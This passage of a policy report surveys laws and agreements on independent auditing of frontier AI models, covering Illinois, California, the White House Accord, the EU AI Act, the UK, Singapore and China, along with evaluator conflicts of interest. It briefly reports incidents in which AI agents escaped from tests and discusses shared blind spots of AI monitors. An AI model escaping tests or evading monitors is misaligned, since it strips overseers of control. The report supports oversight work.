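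The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that just meets the $500 million threshold. Brundage and colleagues think an AAL-2 audit would cost at least roughly that much. For the largest developers, a bad public report would probably hurt more than the fine. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act.

Lawmakers also debated whether enough competent auditors exist. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* quotes the sponsor, Daniel Didech, who pointed to small specialist firms and large international accounting firms. The accounting firms have plenty of staff but little experience with frontier models, while the specialists have the experience but few staff. Still, probably only a handful of companies meet both thresholds, so Illinois needs few audits. Legislators moved the start date from 2027 to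 2028 and, after comments from Anthropic and others, clarified the auditors' qualifications. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, and the first public reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

### California: rules for the auditors

California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to write criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

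Applicants have to submit the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. An IVO can accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. A designated IVO reports each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes in its funding. The agency also has to write procedures for suspending IVOs for reasons such as conflicts of interest, false statements or poor cybersecurity.

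No company has to hire an IVO, and the legal benefit of hiring one is small. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Under an early version of the law, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified product had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person could show otherwise.

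Dropping that presumption gives companies less reason to volunteer, but it also removes the risk that a lenient certifier would attract customers by selling them protection from lawsuits.

AB 1405 regulates auditors directly. From January 1, 2029, anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" must first join a state registry, according to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines such an audit as one that assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, checking a company's compliance with SB 53 would require registration, but measuring how well a model can hack would not. The law would then not cover most of the nonprofit evaluators' current work.

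California's registry under AB 1405 would have a stricter rule on conflicts of interest than Illinois. Illinois excludes an auditor if either side has "a financial interest" in the other, a term the Act doesn't define. AB 1405 also covers business and employment relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. A firm like Accenture, which has a joint business group with Anthropic, would have more trouble meeting California's test. However, licensed accountants can be exempt from some of the registry's independence rules, since the state's accountancy board already regulates them.

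An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, much like the rule for some senior bank examiners. The final version only forbids auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the company during the audit.

At a hearing in July 2025, the Chamber of Commerce objected that registering auditors was premature without standards for them to follow, according to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025). SB 813 partly answers this objection by requiring the agency to set up working groups on standards, whose members include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency's criteria are due a year before the registry opens. But a deadline can't guarantee good standards, and CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it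 is still very difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

### Connecticut, Virginia and Ohio

Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, sets up a pilot in which the Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five independent verification organizations. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* explains that they would check AI systems against risk standards set by the state. Taking part is voluntary, but a company that passes can obtain "evidentiary support" for use in civil cases.

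Virginia's HB 797, from April 2026, requires only a study of whether independent verification organizations (IVOs) would be feasible and useful. Ohio's HB 628, introduced in December 2025 but not enacted, would let the attorney general license IVOs that are independent of the AI industry and use rigorous methods. The attorney general could revoke a license if the IVO's methods became obsolete.

*Key Institutional Considerations* objects that most of these measures focus on frontier models and catastrophic risks. The Illinois definition covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A hiring tool that unfairly rejects thousands of applicants would not qualify, even if it ran on a frontier model. The paper recommends that evaluators examine how organizations use AI and treat each finding as valid only for the setting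 they tested.

The objection fairly describes the Illinois Act, though the Act preserves people's rights under other laws, including laws against discrimination. There is also a case for using scarce frontier evaluators on irreversible harms. Connecticut's pilot examines systems in use, so it comes closer to what the paper recommends.

### Federal access before release

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for the government to examine frontier models before release. The order also provides for classified benchmarks, according to the summary in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the government can get access to models up to 30 days before release, and that the order disclaims any licensing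 requirement.

According to the Lawfare analysis, the system is less voluntary than it looks. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. After seeing this, a company may not feel free to refuse a request for early access.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body for AI, depends on developers' cooperation because current law does not authorize it to license evaluators or to require developers to submit their models. Both federal proposals on outside audits would give CAISI a larger role.

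The government has also kept its framework for these reviews secret. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked Trump on September 9 to publish it. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing in early November. The government could publish the rules, such as which models it reviews and what happens when it finds a problem, without revealing test questions. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether a government test was rigorous or a formality.

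### The White House Accord

Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.) Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

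The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company promises to:

- monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls
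- assign an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and make sure that staff fix any problems

None of the four commitments requires the company to publish what the auditor finds. The Accord also creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding", as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports. The Accord's text leaves open the possibility that the commitments will later become law.

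On December 3, officials met the signatories and set dates, according to the White House's account in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by that date to review compliance.

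Under this schedule, a company can hire its auditor a month before it has settled the minimum standards for the controls the auditor will check. This could be useful if auditors help spot gaps in the draft standards. But an auditor who helps design the controls will later have to judge their own work.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises this problem and the more basic one that the Accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could therefore keep its promise by hiring a large team to attack its monitoring system for months, while another could keep the same promise by paying a business partner to review its documents for a week. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules on who can do them, but the text does leave these points undefined. Business Standard's *US AI accord*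 also notes that the agreement doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method.

The signatories say that standards will follow, and in the Accord they agreed to meet regularly to develop them. According to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026), they have now agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, and they stressed the need for standards on auditing internal safeguards. But the Forum is an industry body, so this would let the companies under audit write the rules for their own auditors. A definition from NIST, or one borrowed from Illinois or California, would be more convincing.

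The administration may say more early in 2027. On October 4, Trump announced an AI task force that will report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If the count began that day, the report would be due around February 1.

### Two proposals in Congress

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have CAISI license IVOs to audit frontier models for catastrophic risks twice a year, according to *Key Institutional Considerations*. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would also require an assessment every six months, but only for the largest frontier developers. The Commerce Department would license the IVOs, and CAISI would develop evaluation standards. Both proposals would require audits twice as often as Illinois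 does.

The Great American AI Act would also protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of willful misconduct. Suppose an auditor carelessly tests the wrong version of a model, reports that the model is safe, and the released version then helps someone cause a disaster. The victims could not sue the auditor, because carelessness is not willful misconduct.

One argument for such immunity is that a single lawsuit could bankrupt a small nonprofit, and fear of lawsuits could leave only large firms willing to do the work. But auditors who can't be liable for negligence have less reason to be thorough. A possible compromise is to cap damages, which would keep some of that incentive without threatening the auditor's survival.

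The draft would also preempt, or override, some state laws on AI governance. Companies would have one set of rules instead of several, which matters more as states add their own requirements. But Congress could replace a state's rules with weaker ones, or prevent states from acting when a new risk appears.

Illinois has tried to avoid this conflict. Its Act lets a company comply by following a state-designated federal law, regulation or guidance document whose audit and incident reporting requirements are substantially equivalent or stricter. If the company then breaks the federal rules, it also violates the Illinois Act. The White House Accord would almost certainly not qualify, because it has no comparable requirements. The Illinois provision avoids duplicate audits while keeping the state's minimum standard, so it addresses much of the case for preemption.

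### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive set out principles for federal legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of AI's risks depends on choices made by developers and the societies that govern them. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), which criticize the plan from opposite political sides, agree on its main parts:

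- **Risk assessments** before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally, as well as before release
- **Mandatory testing** by government agencies or licensed third parties, with government power to block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk
- **Embedded evaluators** with access like an employee's
- **A waiting period** of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to develop its successors
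- **Safety thresholds** that a company has to meet before making its models more capable

The plan would go much further than the Illinois Act, under which an auditor can report a problem but nobody can stop a release. It would also go further than an earlier draft bill from Anthropic, which, according to *Key Institutional Considerations*, would have let the government act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk".

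Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, so he disagrees with the Great American AI Act on preemption. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also reads his proposals as a minimum. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that companies would also remain liable for harm even if they had followed the rules.

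David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry, or one company in it, gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) describes a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic.

One charge is that Anthropic wants to slow its competitors. The proposed rules would bind Anthropic too, and a waiting period could set back a leading company more than one far behind. But slowing everyone can also preserve a leader's advantage, so applying the rules to everyone doesn't rule out that motive. Anthropic's conduct is modest evidence that it is sincere. InfoCom reports that the company postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and plans to try a 14-day waiting period, which is far shorter than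 the one Amodei wants in law.

In the other version, a partisan opinion piece in Hot Air argues that the outside auditors would come from a network of organizations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. The piece overstates the company's control, since METR, for example, takes no money from AI companies. But the field is small and many of its members know each other, so the concern has some basis. Under Amodei's plan, government agencies could do the testing themselves or license others to do it. If they license others, the evaluators' independence would depend on who grants the licenses and which relationships disqualify an applicant. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would address this objection better than having no mandatory testing, which would leave each company to choose its own evaluator.

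Critics on the other side think industry already has too much influence. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) questions whether AI companies should police themselves at all. Binding legislation would address part of that criticism if Congress wrote it independently. Amodei seems to accept that voluntary promises are weak. InfoCom reports that he welcomed the White House Accord but warned that the public could be at risk if even one company retreated from its commitments.

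Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Amodei replies that a ban or pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build such systems first. Testing could help show whether a particular model is too dangerous to release, but it can't resolve that disagreement.

### Could Congress pass a binding law?

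Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. If every Democrat voted for it, the bill would need only four Republican votes.

A presidential veto is the bigger obstacle, because Trump opposes binding AI rules. Overriding one takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which would require the support of 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin expects that to be very hard without weakening the rules so much that they are of little use. Narrower measures, such as whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reports to Congress, might attract enough support. Congress could also attach AI provisions to bills it must pass to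 keep the government running, which would be harder for Trump to veto.

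## What do the European Union and other governments require?

The European Union has a binding law for the most capable AI models, and since August 2, 2026, its executive, the European Commission, has had the power to test them itself. Testing is voluntary for companies in the United Kingdom and Singapore. China requires companies to test a chatbot and file the results before the public can use it, but those tests mostly cover what the chatbot says.

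### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act became law in 2024 and applies to any company that offers AI in the EU, wherever it is based. Its strictest rules for models cover general-purpose models with systemic risk, in practice the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold.

*Article 55*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests. The developer must also reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

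Article 55 doesn't explicitly require anyone outside the company to do the testing. An introductory passage of the Act mentions "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate, which leaves the choice open. In November, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, went further and called the use of outside experts an obligation under the Act for very capable models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But the detailed requirement is in a voluntary code of practice, so a company that hasn't signed the code could dispute it.

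These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed separate rules on high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, to December 2027 and August 2028 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that this delay doesn't directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

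### How the Commission can test a model

*Article 92* of the AI Act, on the European Commission's website, says the AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether its developer complies with the Act, if the documents the developer supplied were not enough. The Office may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of 60 experts. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

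The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, lists what it can demand:

- the model's weights and source code
- the computers that host the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use
- any level of access that the company gives its own employees

The company must not set technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation. The Commission can also order it to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity, which would stop the company from learning their questions. On paper, this access is broader than what OpenAI's November agreements give its embedded assessors, but the list covers the model and its infrastructure and does not mention interviews with staff.

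To judge whether an expert is independent, the Commission looks at shared ownership, management, staff and resources. It also considers any contracts the expert had with the company under evaluation, or with any other AI provider, over at least the previous 12 months. This is a demanding test in such a small field. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce all have agreements with OpenAI, so the Commission would have to weigh those contracts before appointing any of them in 2027, even to test another company's model, but it wouldn't have to reject them. The company under evaluation can object to an expert, but the objection is grounds for dismissal only if the company "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria.

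A company that refuses access, intentionally or through negligence, risks a fine. The European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, it can block a release before opening formal proceedings if there appears to be an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

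Companies have some protection against misuse of these powers. Before fining a company, the Commission has to share its preliminary findings and give the company at least 21 days to reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### When the Code of Practice requires outside evaluators

The Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* in July 2025 to help companies show that they comply with the Act. Only one of its three chapters, Safety and Security, concerns systemic risk (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

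Twenty-one companies have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the leading Chinese developers are not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and find another way to prove that they comply. Signing is not conclusive proof of compliance either.

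With two exceptions, the Code requires a company to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk before it goes on the market, in addition to the company's own tests.

**The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed.** A company releasing a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model, for example, has to show that the new version scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, creates no materially different risk scenario and has no known differences that would increase the risk. The Code also lets companies disregard minor increases in ability. If each of ten updates raised a hacking score by 1 point, a company that compared each version only with the last might never bring in an external evaluator, even though the score had risen by 10 points. Comparing every version with the same original model would prevent this.

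**The company can't find a qualified evaluator.** It must start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If nobody suitable comes forward, it must treat the missing evaluation as added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter because there are few evaluators.

In both cases, the company has to justify the exception to the AI Office.

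### Who qualifies, and what they should get

Evaluators need expertise in the risk they are evaluating, experience in testing models, and good information security. They must also agree to protect trade secrets. Suggested qualifications for members of a testing team include a PhD or three years of relevant work.

The Code defines an independent evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and reaches its conclusions free from the company's control. This is looser than the conditions in September's open letter on embedded evaluators, which ruled out other significant business with the company. Under the Code, a large consulting firm could argue that it does business with a developer without depending on it.

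Companies have to give evaluators "adequate" access, which can include reasoning traces, activations, gradients and a helpful-only version of the model. Evaluators should also get relevant information about the training data, past test results, enough computing power to repeat runs, and engineering help with bugs or refusals that would lower the score. The Code leaves much of this to what is "appropriate", a term that the Access Levels described earlier are meant to interpret.

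The Code's guideline on time is more specific. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most tests, not as a fixed minimum. The reported times for early 2026 releases, listed earlier, were much shorter, although Anthropic and OpenAI had both signed the Code. Other evaluators may have had longer, and the Commission could not yet enforce the rules, so the next few releases will be a better test of whether the Code changes anything.

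### What the AI Office learns

By the time a model goes on the market, the company must give the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the full report.

The company's report must include any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and describe the access they had. Evaluators can instead send that description to the AI Office themselves, which would make it harder for a company to exaggerate the access it gave. The company must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five samples are too few to check a score, but they may reveal a broken task or a model that keeps refusing.

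Unlike officials in Illinois, the AI Office gets its report without redactions, unless a national security law requires them. The public may see much less, because companies have to publish a summary only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

A company generally has to update the report for its most capable models every six months. A deliberate change that undermines the original safety case requires a new assessment before the changed model goes on the market. This is close to the expiry rule that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

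### Protection for independent researchers

The Code also provides for testing after release. Companies promise free access for an "adequate number" of independent evaluators. These evaluators can test the most capable version on the market and the version with the fewest safeguards, and can read the reasoning traces if available. Researchers apply under criteria the company publishes, and the company can't train its models on the researchers' tests without their permission.

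It also promises no "legal or technical retaliation" for testing or publishing. That covers both lawsuits and account bans, the two halves of the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024. In return, researchers must not:

- intentionally disrupt the service
- misuse confidential user data
- use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public
- use their findings to threaten anyone
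- ignore the company's published disclosure procedure

That procedure normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days (about six weeks), which is less than half the usual wait before publishing software flaws. The company can take longer only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would make the risk materially worse.

This is the broadest protection that major AI companies have promised so far, but it doesn't cover everyone. The company chooses the evaluators, and someone who tests the public product without applying gets no clear protection. The access is also meant for work on systemic risks. Under the Code, four risks always count as systemic: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, large cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. Companies have to consider other risks, including discrimination, but may decide that they are not systemic. The pharmacist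 in the earlier example, who studied wrong medicine doses, would probably not be covered.

### What the Commission has done so far

In the first year, the AI Office mainly held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these dialogues as still the Commission's first choice, with its formal powers held in reserve.

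The European Commission used one of those powers within a month, sending its first formal requests for information in late August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set asked developers of advanced models about security, monitoring and independent external evaluations. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients.

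On November 6 the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents, in which their models escaped from tests. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen told journalists that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies don't always know what their agents are doing.

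The companies replied on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. The Commission has not announced a fine or an evaluation under Article 92.

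A case about these incidents would raise the difficult question of whether the Act applies to internal testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, excludes models that companies use only for research and development before putting them on the market. A company could argue that this exemption covers a failed internal test. The Commission could answer that Article 55 also requires developers to reduce risks that come from developing a model. Its case would be stronger if the model was already on sale in Europe. The answer will affect more than these two companies, because it will help determine whether the Act covers the powerful agents that developers use internally.

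The AI Office also needs the means to do its own tests. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building secure environments for testing the most advanced models. Lawfare cites a report in which the policy group Pour Demain found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. For now, the Commission may have to rely heavily on appointed experts.

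People who work with AI providers can report possible violations through a secure whistleblower tool, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. That description may cover outside evaluators.

### Researcher access under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of another EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), gives academics a way to obtain a company's data without its consent. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It doesn't cover AI models themselves, but it can matter for AI built into a platform. In January 2026, for example, the Commission opened a DSA investigation into X over its Grok tool.

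Suppose a university team wants to know how often a video app recommends self-harm content to teenagers. The process has four steps:

1. The team applies to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator. It has to show that it is independent of commercial interests, disclose its funding, explain why it needs the data to study a systemic risk, and promise to keep the data secure and publish the results free of charge.
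2. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides. For many large platforms, that is Ireland. If it approves the application, it sends the company a formal request with a deadline.
3. The company has 15 days to ask for changes. It can object only that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing it would create significant risks to security or confidential information, such as trade secrets. It has to suggest an alternative.
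4. The coordinator then has 15 days to decide whether to change the request.

The main lesson for AI is that a regulator picks the researchers in the second step of the DSA process, whereas the AI company picks them under the Code of Practice. A similar system for AI could let academics apply to the AI Office for access to a model. The security checks would have to be stricter because a helpful-only model can do more damage if misused than most platform data.

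Early experience suggests that a legal right is not enough without enforcement. The DSA also lets researchers, including those at nonprofits, use data that is already public on a platform. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had made this access too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access. By then, the law had applied to the largest platforms for more than two years. The route to non-public data opened only in October 2025, so it has a much shorter record.

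### The United Kingdom: testing by agreement

UK AISI has no statutory right to test a model, so it depends on agreements with developers. Developers cooperate partly because AISI's staff can find problems that the developers want to fix.

For a time, this worked better than the EU's approach. Before its enforcement powers began, the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview without getting access, while UK AISI had already tested the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI did offer the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but that was also voluntary.

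The weakness of the British arrangement became clear in September 2026, when UK AISI missed the Claude release and could not demand access or delay the launch. A legal right to test might have helped, but it could also make companies less willing to share what the law doesn't require. The EU could combine the two approaches by keeping its powers as a backup while trying to build technical relationships like UK AISI's.

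### Singapore: voluntary tests of products

Singapore also relies on voluntary testing, but pays more attention to how businesses use AI. In 2022 it introduced AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit that companies can use to check their systems against principles such as fairness and transparency. A 2025 pilot paired 17 organizations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms.

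This can catch problems that a test of the model alone would miss, such as a hospital's software feeding it the wrong records. It is less suited to finding out whether an unreleased model can help someone make a weapon. Singapore's AI Safety Institute also works on frontier models, including in the double-blind test with Google described earlier, but only when the developer agrees.

### China: testing and filing before release

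China's 2023 rules require a company to complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator if it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice, that includes most general chatbots.

A technical standard from 2024 describes the tests. The company prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, such as political content, discrimination and violations of privacy. People review the model's answers to at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of those answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of questions that it should answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses nearly everything.

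A model could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. The company can do the assessment itself or hire a third party. Regulators can also run their own tests and require the company to explain its training data and algorithms.

China therefore requires many AI services to pass a routine check before launch, which the EU does not. But the check is mainly for controlling content, and it reveals little about whether a model can deceive its developers or hack computer systems. The rules also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public, including those it uses only internally. The regulator doesn't publish the test results, so outsiders can't easily judge how rigorous the tests are.

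### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and it does not stop a company from refusing evaluators access.

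### Who can compel access?

None of these arrangements allows academics or nonprofits to demand access to an unreleased model on their own authority. The DSA comes closest, but it covers platform data and works through a regulator.

| Place | Who can demand access | To what | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act | the Commission, including through experts it appoints | general-purpose models, including weights and source code | fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
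| EU, Code of Practice | nobody directly; companies promise access to evaluators they choose | models with systemic risk, before and after release | harder to show compliance with the Act |
| EU, Digital Services Act | a national regulator, on behalf of approved researchers | data held by very large platforms and search engines | fine of up to 6% of turnover |
| United Kingdom | nobody | whatever the developer agrees to | no legal penalty |
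| Singapore | nobody | whatever the company agrees to | no legal penalty |
| China | the internet regulator | public AI services, with information on training data and algorithms | no lawful launch, or suspension of the service |
| Illinois, from 2028 | an auditor the company hires | materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | fine of up to $1 million for a first violation |

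## Who pays the evaluators, and who checks them?

A legal right of access doesn't make an evaluator independent, because an auditor who can read every file may still go easy on an important customer. Illinois, California and the EU have rules on some conflicts of interest, but most current evaluations are done under private agreements. NPR reported that, without uniform rules, evaluators face a lopsided balance of power with the companies they assess.

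### How an evaluator can lose independence

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors partly by who controls them. A company that reviews itself gets the lowest grade, followed by a second team under the same managers, and then a separate organization that the company pays. The highest grade goes to an auditor that is appointed and paid by someone other than the company and has enforceable rights of access. In most outside audits of algorithms, the audited company pays. METR is hard to grade because it refuses companies' money but can't demand access.

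A fee can influence evaluators even if it doesn't depend on the result, because they may expect to lose the next contract if their report is critical. Free use of models can have a similar effect. METR says it uses "significant free tokens" from AI companies for its evaluations, research and engineering. Such tokens can be worth a lot, as the cost of the Hugging Face investigation showed.

Depending on one client is also risky. According to Brundage and colleagues, the usual warning threshold in other industries is 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees coming from one client. Evaluators would find it hard to stay below that threshold in frontier AI. An evaluator paid equally by six frontier developers, with no other clients, would get about 17% of its income from each. Either the threshold would have to be higher, or evaluators would need clients other than frontier developers.

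Owning shares in the audited company creates a more direct conflict of interest, since an unfavorable report could lower their value. But many experts own shares in companies where they used to work, and they can't always sell them quickly if the company is private. Brundage and colleagues would therefore bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

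People also move between AI companies and evaluators. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* names two recent recruits, one from Anthropic and one from Google DeepMind. Knowing how the companies work makes such people good at the job. But they may have to judge their friends' work, or may hope to return to the company later. A waiting period between jobs would reduce this problem but also shrink a small pool of experts. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could do narrow technical tasks on an audit without leading it.

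Evaluators can disclose their funding more easily than the beliefs they share with the companies they evaluate. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, by Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, cites a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology that evaluators and company staff often have the same friends and similar ideas about AI risk. If they all worry about the same dangers, they may all overlook another one. Working side by side could make this more likely. Lilian Edwards, a legal scholar, told Krywko that embedding auditors with staff was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

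AI tools can have shared blind spots too. Evaluators increasingly use models to search logs, and *Who Audits Whom* warns that a model is likely to miss the same faults as another copy of itself. Suppose the company's monitor and the evaluator's model each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 1% of them (0.10 × 0.10). If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, the share is

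0.10 × 0.10 + 0.5 × √(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.90) = 5.5%

The second check is then much less valuable than it looks. Evaluators can reduce the overlap by using a model from a different developer.

Even an evaluator with no financial ties to a company needs its cooperation. METR was unusually open about this in its Frontier Risk Report, writing that the need for good relationships had affected the project's design and how hard METR pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but avoiding comparisons made the report less useful to customers and policymakers, even if every published statement was accurate.

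### What the contracts allow

Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, evaluators must submit even academic papers for "review and approval in writing". The excerpts don't set a deadline for OpenAI's answer or limit its reasons for refusing, although other parts of the contracts may.

The agreement's broad definition of confidential information includes the evaluator's own work product and the "terms and conditions of this Agreement", so an evaluator may be unable to tell readers what restrictions it accepted. It also covers the outputs of any version of a model that OpenAI hasn't released to the public. If an evaluator finds that a helpful-only version gives dangerous biological advice, it still needs permission to publish that result even after OpenAI releases the ordinary version, because OpenAI will probably never release the helpful-only one.

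Under another, less restrictive excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and researchers may publish noncommercial work based on the public version of OpenAI's technology.

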